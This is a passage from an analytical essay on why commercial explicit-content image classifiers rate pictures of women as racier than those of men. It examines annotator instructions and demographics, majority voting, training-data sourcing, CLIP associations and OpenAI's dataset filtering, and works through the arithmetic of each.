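Hive discloses the most. It calls its published class descriptions an attempt to explain its "ground truth definitions", the standards its scores are meant to reflect. The descriptions cover many borderline cases. For example, leggings and yoga pants are neither explicit nor suggestive, and a man in a crop top counts as shirtless if his navel shows. The descriptions do not mention pregnancy.

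When Hive announced three new classes, it also explained how it created one of them, "undressed". Much as in the projects that Miceli and colleagues observed, the demand came from clients, who wanted to catch the racier suggestive pictures without also flagging swimwear on a beach. Hive added new labels to images it had already used for training and collected more examples, which gave it 2.6 million labelled images for the class.

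The same announcement says that Hive added training examples to correct some errors in older classes, where its model had sometimes mistaken acne cream for a sexual fluid and studio microphones for guns. It does not mention a comparison of women and men, or say who Hive's more than five million contributors are, what instructions they saw, or how the company resolved their disagreements. The published definitions may be the annotators' instructions, a summary of them, or a description that Hive wrote afterwards for customers.

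Microsoft publishes severity levels for its newer product and a guide to its use and limitations, the *Transparency Note*. The *Transparency Note* advises customers to test whether the product's errors affect some demographic groups more than others. It does not explain who labelled the training images or what instructions they were given. The public definition of "racy" for the older service that rated Mauro's photographs is a single sentence.

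Amazon has a format for this kind of information, the AI Service Card, which it introduced in 2022 to cover matters such as intended uses, limitations and fairness (AWS, 2022). One of the first three cards was for Rekognition's face matching, but Amazon does not seem to have published one for Rekognition's content moderation. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* describes human reviewers, but customers recruit them to check the classifier's results, and they are not the people who labelled its training images.

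Google's customers cannot see its labelling instructions either. So for all three companies whose tools The Guardian tested, outsiders don't know whether annotators gave their opinions, applied a detailed rule, or worked from a one-line definition. Anyone trying to repair a classifier needs to know this. For example, choosing different annotators could have changed Microsoft's results if its instructions let them decide whether bras were racy, but not if the instructions told them to label bras as racy.

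## Choosing annotators and combining their judgments

When instructions leave room for judgment, the labels depend on who the annotators are. Margaret Mitchell suspects that straight men labelled the photographs used to train the commercial detectors. The Guardian suggested that annotators from a more conservative culture could make the ratings look biased in the United States and Europe.

Mitchell also said that companies should have analysed who labels their data, to make sure that it reflects a range of views. No company appears to have published such an analysis for an explicit-content classifier. Hive has disclosed some totals, but they don't show how many of its contributors were straight men. At one point, its NSFW model had been trained on more than 80 million human annotations, and the company had nearly two million contributors worldwide.

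### What the conjecture requires

The conjecture can explain a gap only if straight men did much of the labelling and their instructions let them use their own judgment. They must also rate pictures of women as racier than comparable pictures of men by a wider margin than other annotators do. It would not be enough for them to call all pictures racy more readily, because that would raise the scores of men's pictures too.

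Suppose that annotators label comparable pictures of women and men. Let G_s be the share of the women's pictures that straight men call racy, minus the share of the men's pictures that they call racy. Let G_o be the same difference for all other annotators. If straight men supply a share m of the labels, the gap in the whole set is

G = m G_s + (1 − m) G_o.

If G_s and G_o are equal, the mix of annotators has no effect. If G_s is 20 percentage points for straight men and G_o is 10 for other annotators, a workforce with 80% straight men produces a gap of 18 points. Reducing their share to 50% lowers the gap to 15 points, and a workforce with no straight men still produces a gap of 10 points.

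Annotators from a conservative culture who disapprove of bare skin on anyone would likewise flag more pictures of both women and men. They would widen the gap only if their extra strictness was greater for women.

### The DIVE ratings

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, introduced DIVE, an image dataset that records each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. The researchers chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs, with 300 categorised as sexually explicit, 250 as violent and 450 as biased. Five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged each pair, and the researchers gave priority to pairs on which those raters and the original submitter disagreed most.

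The main results come from 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread about evenly over the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 pairs and rated each one twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the picture and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Each pair received about 32 ratings.

Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. It would probably have been higher if the researchers had not looked for disputed pictures.

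| Groups compared | Mean harm to self | Probability that the first group scores higher, harm to self | The same, harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. The researchers calculated the figure for gender by comparing women with men of the same age group and ethnicity who had rated pictures on the same topic. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and gender is a poor predictor of how any one person will rate a picture. Agreement was 0.25 among women, 0.24 among men and 0.24 between the two groups.

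Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see what this would mean for explicit images. For each picture, they drew five ratings from women and five from men, averaged each set, and checked whether only one average crossed the threshold for "unsafe". They did this 100 times and counted a picture only if the same split occurred in at least half of the draws. In each of the three categories, women flagged between 9 and 14 pictures that men passed, and also flagged most of the pictures that men flagged. In the explicit category, that is at most 14 of 300 pictures, or just under 5%.

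The raters' ethnicity mattered for explicit images too. South Asian raters flagged several that the other raters did not, and Latinx raters disagreed more over explicit content. Age made no large difference.

#### Why women's higher scores do not settle the question

In these results, women flagged more pictures than men did, which complicates Mitchell's conjecture. A developer who replaced male annotators with women to get more lenient labels could end up with a stricter classifier.

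But the raters were judging harm, and people can find a picture sexual without finding it harmful. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) examines comments that some raters left. One White woman objected to a picture of a secretary because a woman can sit at a table "without looking stereotypically provocative". A man might have found the secretary equally provocative but given the picture a harm score of 0. If they had been asked whether the picture was racy, both might have said yes.

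DIVE also shows how strict female and male annotators were overall, while the conjecture concerns the gap between how often they flag pictures of women and pictures of men. The researchers did not vary the gender of the person shown, and the prompts mentioned women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys. Suppose male annotators would flag 30% of pictures of women and 10% of comparable pictures of men, while female annotators would flag 35% and 25%. Female annotators would be stricter about both, but their gap would be 10 points, compared with 20 for male annotators. Hiring more women would then raise the number of flags and narrow the gap.

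The ratings offer even less evidence of how people in a conservative culture would judge the images. All the raters lived in one of two Western countries, spoke fluent English and had agreed in advance to take part in studies with harmful content. People who avoid such studies may well object most to explicit pictures.

#### Trained raters and simulated ones

A company could try to reduce the influence of annotators' backgrounds by training them in a policy, as in prescriptive annotation. The five policy-trained raters in DIVE flagged 24% of the images by majority vote. According to the 2024 paper, a quarter of the images were judged safe by most of the trained raters but unsafe by the wider pool. This mismatch was greatest for bias and smaller for explicit images.

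Even so, raters and classifiers often disagreed about explicit images. Rastogi and colleagues compared the trained raters' majority label with those of two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three labelled 115 of the 300 explicit pairs safe and 51 unsafe, but they disagreed on the other 134.

The researchers did not collect the trained raters' demographics, so any difference between these raters' verdicts and the wider pool's could come from the policy, the raters' backgrounds, or both. A vendor that wants to know whether training removes the effect of background would have to record its trained annotators' backgrounds too.

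Another way to get a range of views is to ask a language model to imitate different people. Rastogi and colleagues gave the same rating task to a small Gemma model that reads both images and text. They compared its scores with the human ones using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. The average was 0.024 when the prompt included no demographic information, and 0.23 when it told the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as young Black women. Adding examples of human ratings did not improve the match further.

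Even the higher figure is weak, and the demographic details may not be the reason for it, because the prompts also differed in how they described the scale. The prompt with demographic details defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the one without them gave only the range from 0 to 4. A model that isn't told which end of the scale means "harmful" will do worse. A larger, newer model might match people's ratings more closely, but a developer would still need ratings from real people to check it.

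### Who sees whom as sexual

A test of the conjecture has to vary the gender of both the viewer and the person pictured. In *The Effects of Clothing and Dyad Sex Composition on Perceptions*, Abbey, Cozzarelli and colleagues (1987) asked people to judge two students photographed in a classroom. The students' genders and how revealing their clothes were varied between photographs. Male viewers rated the pictured women as more "sexy" and "seductive" than female viewers did, but they did not consistently do the same for the pictured men. The conjecture requires this pattern. The pictured women also received higher sexual ratings than the men, whether they sat beside a man or a woman.

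These viewers were judging a person's character almost forty years ago. Annotators judge a picture, and "racy" might mean several things. If they take it to mean "attractive to me", the choice of annotators could matter a great deal. In *Sex-specific but not sexually explicit*, a study of how people's pupils respond to pictures of adults, 20 men and 25 women also rated the sexual appeal of the people shown. The men rated women as more appealing than men whether the figures were dressed, blurred or naked. The women rated men as more appealing than women in the blurred and naked versions. If annotators followed their own attraction, a group of mostly straight men would therefore rate pictures of women as racier than pictures of men, and a group of mostly straight women could do the opposite.

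Other judgments depend much less on the viewer. In *What drives female objectification?*, men and women judged 56 women on three questions about sexual intent, such as openness to casual sex. Men gave higher ratings than women did on two of the questions, but the viewer's gender explained only about 1% of the variation, and men and women agreed on which women seemed to show more intent. Both groups judged only women, so the result doesn't show how either would rate comparable men.

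#### Matched photographs from Instagram

The experiment closest to an annotator's task is by Plieger, Groote and colleagues (2021), in *The Association Between Sexism, Self-Sexualization, and the Evaluation of Sexy Photos*. In it, 680 women and 236 men rated 14 pairs of Instagram photographs, each pair showing a man and a woman in similar situations, such as sitting on a weight bench in sportswear. They scored each picture from 1 to 7 for how sexually revealing the clothing was, how appropriate the picture was for Instagram, and how attractive it was.

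Female raters found the pictures slightly more revealing than male raters did (4.05 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less appropriate. The published test statistics imply that female raters' revealingness scores were about 0.12 points higher than male raters' for pictures of men and about 0.07 points higher for pictures of women. The gap between pictures of women and pictures of men was therefore wider among male raters, as the conjecture predicts, but by well under a tenth of a point.

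Sexual orientation was not associated with how revealing or appropriate people found the pictures, but it was associated with their ratings of attractiveness, especially among men. This is evidence against the "straight" part of Mitchell's conjecture for annotators who judge clothing, though her conjecture remains plausible for those who confuse raciness with attractiveness.

Raters' habits and attitudes were at least as informative as their gender. Instagram use explained about 4% of the variation in how appropriate raters found the women's pictures, while gender explained 1%. Raters who didn't use Instagram were stricter. Age correlated moderately with how revealing raters found the pictures, but the paper's coefficient is inconsistent with its text on whether older or younger raters found them more revealing.

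In the same study, women who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring sexism towards women found the photographs less appropriate. The correlations were weak, and slightly stronger for pictures of men (−0.13 and −0.19 on the questionnaire's two scales) than for pictures of women (−0.11 and −0.14). This hints that women with more conservative attitudes judge pictures of both sexes more strictly, which would not widen the gap. Men's answers showed no such association, and the comparison is between individuals rather than cultures.

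Average revealingness was about 4.0 for both the men's and the women's pictures, but this does not show that people judge the two alike, because Plieger and colleagues had already removed the pairs that people judged differently. They had tested 25 pairs on 31 people and kept a pair only if those people put the man and the woman in the same category for both posing and amount of clothing. The removed pairs are the ones most useful to an auditor.

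#### Women rating generated images

The raters in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* were all women, aged 35 or younger and living in Britain. Three of them judged each of 1,200 images on a six-point scale from "safe for work" to "not safe for work". Their agreement was 0.57, more than twice the figure in DIVE. Their question was narrower, about nudity and sexualisation instead of harm, and the images had not been chosen for being disputed.

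If female raters did score women from neutrally worded prompts as less sexualised than men from positively worded ones, by about 0.6 points, then they do not always see women as more sexual than men. The direction of this difference needs checking, because the software the researchers used normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. Read that way, their table gives the women the higher scores. In either case, the image generators produced different pictures for the different prompts, so the scores reflect the pictures' content as well as how the raters saw them.

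#### The missing experiment

None of these studies had annotators apply a vendor's "racy" label to matched pictures under the vendor's instructions. A company that knows who its annotators are could do this cheaply. Straight men and other annotators would each label pictures of women and comparable pictures of men, giving four sets of labels. With n labels in each set, the standard error of G_s − G_o is at most about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, or roughly 800 labels per set. Labels from the same person or on the same picture are not independent, so the true requirement is higher, but it would still be a tiny fraction of Hive's 80 million annotations.

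### How majority voting enlarges a difference

When several annotators label the same picture, the developer has to combine their answers. Majority voting is a common method, and it can turn a moderate difference of opinion into a large difference in labels.

Suppose 60% of all available annotators would flag a certain picture of a woman and 40% would flag the matching picture of a man. The developer picks five annotators at random for each picture and records the majority's answer. If p is the share of annotators who would flag a picture, the chance that at least three of the five do so is

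P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This is 68.3% for p = 0.6 and 31.7% for p = 0.4. The gap grows from 20 points to about 37, and a larger panel widens it further.

| Annotators per picture | Woman's picture flagged | Man's picture flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 37 |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 51 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 69 |

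(The table rounds each figure separately.)

Developers usually add annotators to make labels more reliable, and here that works. Two panels of 25 would be more likely to reach the same verdict than two panels of three. But the final label records only which side had the majority, so the size of the minority is lost.

Voting can also narrow the gap. If 20% of annotators would flag the woman's picture and 5% the man's, a majority of five would flag them 5.8% and 0.1% of the time, which reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to less than six. Panels of five widen small gaps when between about 24% and 76% of annotators would flag the pictures, and narrow them outside that range. Voting therefore widens the gap for the pictures that divide people most, such as gym photographs or swimwear.

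Majority voting also makes the choice of annotators more important. Imagine that 70% of straight men and 20% of other annotators would flag a photograph of a woman lifting weights. If straight men make up 70% of the workforce, 55% of all annotators would flag the photograph, and the majority of a five-person panel would flag it 59% of the time. If straight men make up half the workforce, those figures fall to 45% and 41%. Majority voting therefore turns a 10-point difference among annotators into a difference of about 19 points in the labels.

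Quality control can reinforce the majority's judgments. Hive reported that its NSFW model was 97% accurate, compared with about 93% for an individual annotator. Measuring an annotator's accuracy requires a standard to compare their labels with. If a company used the majority's label as that standard, annotators who regularly refused to call women's gym photographs suggestive would appear inaccurate. If the company then removed inaccurate annotators, it would lose their dissent, and later panels would agree more than the original workforce did.

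### Keeping the votes

A developer can instead keep every vote and train the classifier on the share of annotators who flagged each picture. In the example with 60% and 40%, this classifier gives the two pictures scores of 0.6 and 0.4, while one trained on the majority vote of five annotators gives them 0.68 and 0.32.

A threshold of 0.5 still separates the two pictures, so keeping the votes does not remove the gap by itself. The advantage is that the score estimates the share of annotators who would call a picture racy. If a platform wants to hide only pictures that at least two-thirds of annotators would call racy, it can set the first model's threshold at 0.67, and both pictures pass. With the second model, the same threshold hides the woman's picture, although only 60% of annotators called it racy.

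The individual votes also show which pictures annotators disagreed about. A majority label doesn't record this, because it is the same whether the vote was three to two or unanimous. If annotators disagree about many gym photographs, a developer could take that as a sign that the instructions need a rule for them.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of the share of annotators who would flag a picture. If the true share is 60%, the standard error with five annotators is 22 percentage points. With 25 annotators it is 10 points, at five times the cost. A developer can often use fewer than 25 because the model learns from many similar pictures, and the errors in their labels partly cancel out.

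### Choosing a jury

Keeping the votes preserves disagreement, but it still gives most weight to whichever groups supplied most of the annotators. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose each group's weight openly. The method needs a dataset that records which annotator gave each label and some of the annotators' characteristics. It works in four steps.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new example.
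2. The developer decides on the make-up of a jury, for example five women and five men.
3. The software repeatedly fills the seats at random with annotators who have the required characteristics, and predicts each juror's decision.
4. It averages the decisions within each jury and reports the median of those averages, along with displays that show how the jurors differed.

For the weightlifting photograph from earlier, a jury of ten that included seven straight men would give an average of 0.55, and one that included five would give 0.45. The developer could see this effect and change the jury without having anyone relabel a picture. The make-up of the workforce influences majority votes in a similar way, but it usually depends on where the company recruited and who accepted the work.

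The method predicts particular people's opinions from the labels they gave. This is a better basis than asking a language model to imitate "a woman aged 18 to 27", but the predictions can still be wrong, especially for annotators who labelled few pictures or for kinds of picture they never saw.

Reserving jury seats by gender may also help less than it seems. In DIVE, women agreed with each other barely more than they agreed with men, so two juries with the same number of women could reach different verdicts. Plieger and colleagues' results suggest that developers might do better to choose jurors by experience, such as whether they use the platform. But if all kinds of jurors judge pictures of women more strictly than pictures of men, changing who is on the jury won't remove the gap.

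Jury learning is useful only where annotators gave their own judgment, because if they all applied one rule, the model has no differences of opinion to learn from. The developer must also have recorded who the annotators were. A vendor that stored only the majority label for each image would have to collect new labels before trying the method.

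## Collecting training images and what a model learns from them

Developers usually collect explicit images from one kind of source and harmless images from another, so women can be common in the explicit images and scarce in the harmless ones. When this happens, the model learns to use gender as a sign of explicit content, even if every label is correct and gender is not part of the category definition.

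### Where the images come from

Pornography is easy to collect in bulk because websites have already sorted it. *NSFW Data Scraper* (2019), a free set of scripts by the data scientist Alexander Kim (alex000kim), downloads images in five categories: "porn", "hentai", "sexy", "neutral" and "drawings". Most of the images come from Reddit forums. Kim assigned each forum a category, which applies to every picture in it, so nobody has to label pictures one by one. He calls the categories loosely defined and warns that the data are noisy. His examples of "sexy" pictures are nude photographs, Playboy and bikinis. When the scripts came out, the technology news site Synced (2019) put the collection at more than 220,000 images, and its description of "sexy" also included beach volleyball.

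Gant Laborde, a software developer, used the scripts to train a free detector with the same five categories as NSFW-CNN, one of the models in Leu and colleagues' audit. The project page on his GantMan account lists its accuracy as 93%. Users of an early version he put online soon found it "overly sensitive to females". He retrained it over several weeks with new images and found it far more accurate in use, but he published no error rates by gender.

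The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. Kim's scripts build the test set by moving 2,000 random images per category out of the training set, so women and men appear in much the same proportions in both. If gender helps predict the label in the training set, it also helps in the test set. Laborde remarked that test data usually comes "from the same well" as the training data.

He also cleaned the data by checking the pictures where the trained model disagreed with the label. This finds stray mistakes. But if harmless swimwear pictures of women are labelled "sexy" and the model has learned to classify them that way, its output matches the label and the pictures never come up for review.

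Three of the research image collections listed in *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024) record only whether a picture is explicit, while a fourth, NudeNet, also records which body parts are exposed. A developer cannot tell from an explicit-or-not label how many of the explicit pictures show women. Gehl, Moyer-Horner and Yeo (2017), in *Training Computers to See Internet Pornography*, examined computer-science papers on detecting pornography and found that they treated women's bodies as the standard case. Male genitals were largely missing from this research.

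Art collections also contain more female nudes than male ones. For *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, researchers gathered 3,173 pictures that the online collection WikiArt had tagged as male or female nudes, and about four-fifths were female. Image generators may reflect a similar imbalance in their training images. The Stable Diffusion models in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* always gave nude women female genitals, but they also gave female genitals to some of the nude men, in 12% of images. Models trained on many more images of nude women than of nude men might well make this mistake, though the study did not count the training images.

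Collections of ordinary pictures often contain more men than women. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), a version of the ImageNet study described earlier, used face-analysis software to count 73,746 men and 26,840 women. The software estimated an average age of 33 for the men and 26 for the women. These counts are rough, and Prabhu and Birhane warn that such software makes many errors.

### How gender becomes a useful cue

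Let a be women's share of the people in the explicit class and b their share in the neutral class. The odds that a woman's picture is explicit, divided by the odds that a man's is, are then

[a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)].

If women are 90% of the people in the explicit class and 40% in the neutral class, the odds that a person is in the explicit class are 13.5 times as high for women as for men (9 divided by 2/3), whatever the relative sizes of the two classes. Real collections can come close to this ratio. Pairing WikiArt's nudes, which show four women for every man, with ImageNet's people as the neutral class would give odds about 11 times as high for women.

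If the explicit and harmless classes in the 90% and 40% example are the same size, 69% of the pictures of women are explicit, compared with 14% of the pictures of men. A model that used only gender would reach 75% accuracy by flagging every picture of a woman and none of a man, while guessing would reach 50%. But it would flag every harmless picture of a woman.

A real model sees much more than gender, but gender can still tip its decision. Let L measure the evidence from everything else in the picture, such as clothing, pose and setting. It is the number of times more common those features are among explicit pictures than among neutral ones. If the features and gender are independent within each class, the odds that a picture is explicit are

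- for a woman, L × 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 L
- for a man, L × 0.1/0.6 = L/6.

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags a picture when these odds exceed 1, which means L must be above 0.44 for a woman's picture and above 6 for a man's.

| Evidence from the rest of the picture | L | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as common in neutral pictures | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Equally common in both | 1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
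| Five times as common in explicit pictures | 5 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| A thousand times as common in explicit pictures | 1,000 | 0.9996 | 0.994 |

Gender makes no practical difference to how the model classifies the last picture, which is plainly pornographic. It decides the result for the other three, and gym photographs, swimwear and medical images are likely to fall in this range. The first row is likely to produce false alarms, because the model flags a woman whose clothes and pose suggest a harmless picture. In the third row, the model passes a man's picture although everything except his gender suggests an explicit one. Since 45% of such pictures of men are explicit, relying on gender makes the model miss explicit pictures of men as well as raise false alarms for women.

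These scores are the best available predictions for new pictures with the same mix of women and men as the training set, so they are not errors in the statistical sense. On a platform with a different mix, they are wrong even as predictions. Using gender raises overall accuracy when the mix is the same, but it also leads the classifier to wrongly flag harmless pictures, mostly of women.

If each class had equal numbers of women and men, gender would not predict the class overall, but it could still do so within some kinds of picture. For example, if the women in the neutral class all sit at desks while many of the men are on beaches, the training set has no neutral picture of a woman on a beach. The model can then still learn to treat bare shoulders as a sign of explicit content only on women.

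OpenAI had to prevent a similar shortcut when it trained the "racy" classifier for DALL·E 3. To teach the classifier to notice small offensive areas, engineers pasted racy images onto harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area. The classifier could then have learned that any pasted rectangle meant "racy", so the engineers made a second set with harmless images pasted in the same places. Only the content of the rectangle then predicted the label. The published account doesn't describe a comparable pairing of images of women and men.

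A detector does not necessarily rely on gender just because gender predicts the labels in its training data. Heat maps centred on women's faces suggest that LAION's detector does rely on gender. To calculate how well gender predicts the labels in a commercial classifier's training data, an outsider would need women's share of each class, which the vendors in the Guardian's test do not appear to publish.

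### What a search brings back

The words a developer types into a search engine also influence which women appear in a collection. Journalists at the German public broadcaster Deutsche Welle measured this in *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), an analysis of more than 20,000 images and websites. They searched Google Images for women of different nationalities and ran the pictures through SafeSearch, Google's explicit-content detector.

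SafeSearch rated more than 40% of the pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women as likely to be racy, compared with 5% for German women and 4% for American women. The language of the search made almost as much difference. Searching for "Brazilian women" in English returned 41 racy pictures out of 100, compared with 9 for the same phrase in Portuguese.

SafeSearch is an imperfect tool for this purpose, since the Guardian's journalists later found that it rated harmless pictures of women as racy. The DW journalists looked at every picture it had marked as likely to be racy and judged the results still useful, but they do not describe a similar check of the pictures it had not marked. Still, a general tendency to rate women too strictly cannot easily explain why one phrase returned over four times as many racy pictures as its translation, so the two searches must have returned different kinds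 of picture.

The websites hosting the pictures may explain these results. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to pages with objectifying content, compared with 16 for German women and 6 for French women. Many of the sites belonged to agencies offering foreign brides to Western men, who search in English. Google acknowledged that its results reflected stereotypes on the web and said it was working on solutions. DW did not report searches for men, so its figures cannot show a gap between women and men.

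A developer who used the English search to collect pictures of Brazilian women would have to decide what to do with the 41 pictures. Putting them in a "racy" class might be correct under the definition, but it would make looking Brazilian a cue for raciness. Discarding them would leave 59 Brazilian women in the neutral class for every 96 American women. Searching in Portuguese would avoid much of the problem before anyone labelled a picture.

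ImageNet also began with image searches, and its categories show how a pattern that a detector learned in training can be reported as a finding about other data. Besides bikinis, the high-scoring categories that Prabhu and Birhane chose to inspect were two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (average scores of 0.80 and 0.77), miniskirts (0.62) and bras (0.61). On a scale from 0 for female to 1 for male, the people in these categories averaged between 0.16 and 0.19. ImageNet also has a category for swimming trunks, but it is not one of the five.

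The detector that produced these scores has the same name and categories as Laborde's, and Prabhu and Birhane added up its scores for "porn", "hentai" and "sexy". Kim's scripts had put bikinis in the "sexy" category, so the detector's makers had trained it to score bikinis highly, and a high score for a bikini picture is weak evidence that the picture is objectionable. Prabhu and Birhane used the scores to narrow the search to about 7,000 pictures, and five volunteers agreed that 61 of these were pornographic, were voyeuristic or otherwise exposed someone's private parts.

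### Associations that come with CLIP

Many developers start from CLIP and train only the last part of a detector themselves. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, which it chose using a list of queries that included common words from English Wikipedia. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. Training made each picture's list more similar to the list for its own caption and less similar to the lists for other captions. If web captions describe women in sexual terms more often than they do men, training will make the lists for pictures of women more similar to those for sexual words.

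In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for this in nine CLIP models. Eight came from OpenAI, and the ninth was trained on LAION-400M, in which *Multimodal datasets* had found pornography and misogynistic text. The researchers collected 20 pictures each of women and men from Google for three occupations, using searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", and removed any that were sexually suggestive. They compared each picture with sexual descriptions, such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress", and with job titles.

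For a picture x, let

s(x) = average similarity to the sexual descriptions − average similarity to the job titles.

The effect size d is the women's average s minus the men's, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the pictures. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Field | Range of d across the nine models | Models with a statistically significant effect |
|---|---|---|
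| Science | −0.07 to 0.65 | 3 |
| Medicine | 0.18 to 1.11 | 7 |
| Business | 0.32 to 1.20 | 8 |

Women in ordinary professional pictures were thus closer to sexual descriptions, relative to job titles, than men were. However, a model that placed women and men equally close to "person to kiss", but women further from "surgeon", would also produce a positive d. That would be a bias about work, and it need not affect a nudity detector. The published effect sizes do not show whether women were closer to the sexual descriptions or further from the job titles.

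Another experiment used photographs of ten women, each wearing a black shirt in some pictures and only a black bra on top in others, with the same range of expressions. Seven of the nine models linked words for anger more closely to the pictures with the shirt. Five did so for sadness, while most showed no reliable difference for happiness. Captioning software that uses CLIP mentioned the women's emotions less than half as often when the women wore the bra. Wolfe and colleagues call this objectification, meaning that the model treats a woman more as a body and less as a person with feelings. They had no equivalent photographs of men, so they could not test whether a bare male chest has the same effect.

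#### How a detector inherits the association

A simple detector built on CLIP multiplies each number in a picture's list x by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a score:

z = w · x + c, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the list of weights and c is a constant. If μ_W and μ_M are the average lists for harmless pictures of women and men, the average gap in z is w · (μ_W − μ_M). Developers usually freeze CLIP, so training can change w but not the two averages. If CLIP places harmless pictures of women nearer to sexual content than it places harmless pictures of men, weights that pick out sexual content will tend to raise the women's scores, even if the detector's own training set is balanced.

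Training can avoid the gap by choosing weights that keep the difference between μ_W and μ_M from affecting the output, though this may reduce accuracy. Stable Diffusion's safety checker had a much smaller gap than LAION's detector, even though both use the same kind of encoder. The association comes from the encoder, and the rest of the detector determines how much it affects the output. Training on a set in which a woman's picture has 13.5 times the odds of being explicit favours weights that increase that effect.

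#### Evidence from newer models

Later work supports the view that these associations depend on a model's training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports this link across vision-language encoders, the family that includes CLIP. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models and found evidence that the models had learned people's biases about faces.

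Newer vision-language models can describe a picture in neutral words while their internal representations remain gendered. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji tested four openly available models on more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the person, but when forced to guess, all four called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

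The researchers also compared the models' internal numbers for each part of a picture with lists of male and female words. For some occupations, such as babysitting, these numbers were closer to the female words even though the models output "male". Changing the colour of the clothing from blue to pink substantially weakened the internal association with men.

The results from Marin-Llobet and colleagues matter to anyone who builds a detector on a model's internal numbers instead of its written answers. Asking the model questions about gender would not reveal which associations the detector receives, and a pink top could trigger some of them even when the wearer's face is hidden. However, the study did not test nudity or suggestiveness, and the four models it used are not the most recent.

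### From a filtered collection to the next model

Image generators built on CLIP can reproduce its associations, and their makers use detectors to limit the effects. Wolfe and colleagues asked one such generator for 100 pictures each of a female and a male 18-year-old, without mentioning anything sexual. Two researchers judged 75% and 88% of the female pictures to be sexualised, and 9% and 12% of the male ones. Laborde's detector flagged 47% of the female pictures and 3% of the male ones. The detector therefore understated the gap the researchers found, in percentage points, and cannot have created it, although both researchers were members of the study's team.

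OpenAI tried to prevent explicit output from DALL·E 2 by filtering the training images. It wrote a specification for each category it wanted to filter and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. People then labelled pictures that the current filter had flagged, most of which were harmless. If the labellers judge women fairly, this step should make the filter less likely to flag harmless pictures of them, because wrongly flagged pictures go back into the filter's training data as safe examples.

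In a second step, OpenAI looked for explicit pictures that the filter had missed. It took known explicit pictures that the filter tended to misclassify and searched for similar ones among hundreds of millions of unlabelled images. If most of the known pictures show women, such a search will mostly find more pictures of women, and explicit pictures of men may stay rare. OpenAI did not publish the proportions.

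The finished filters removed proportionally more captions with "woman" than with "man", and OpenAI responded by reweighting the pictures that remained. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the collection before or after filtering. If p is the estimated probability that it came from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight in training is

p / (1 − p).

A picture with p = 0.8 belongs to a type that is four times as common in the unfiltered collection as in the filtered one, so it counts four times. The engineers deliberately kept this classifier weak by using a single layer on a small CLIP model, because a stronger one might have learned the filters' exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filters had made less common.

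The reweighting worked well by OpenAI's measure. The drops of 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man" became a 1% drop for one word and a 1% rise for the other. OpenAI's account lists the words in inconsistent order, so it is unclear which one rose. On prompts that had shown the problem, the generator also behaved much more like a model trained on unfiltered data.

That model had produced more men than women for "a ceo", and OpenAI did not claim to have corrected the original imbalance. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of picture that the filters have removed completely. If no pictures of women in swimwear remain, the extra weight goes to pictures of women in other clothes, which restores the totals but not the variety.

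For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also ran its racy classifier on every picture the generator produced. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, such as one for a picnic in a park. This happened across genders but was most noticeable with women. When the classifier flagged a picture, OpenAI generated it again, using the classifier to steer the generator away from anything similar. The classifier therefore influences how the generator draws women, as well as which pictures are blocked.

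Filtering can also affect later detectors if a developer takes the neutral images for a new detector from a collection that an older one has filtered. At the false positive rates that LAION's detector had on Google's captioned pictures (18.5% for women and 0.7% for men), filtering a neutral class that is 40% women would reduce their share to 35%. The odds ratio in the earlier example would rise from 13.5 to about 16.5, even though every remaining label would still be correct. The new detector would also lose the examples it needs most, which are the harmless pictures of women that the older detector mistook for explicit ones.

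## Deciding what neutral treatment would mean

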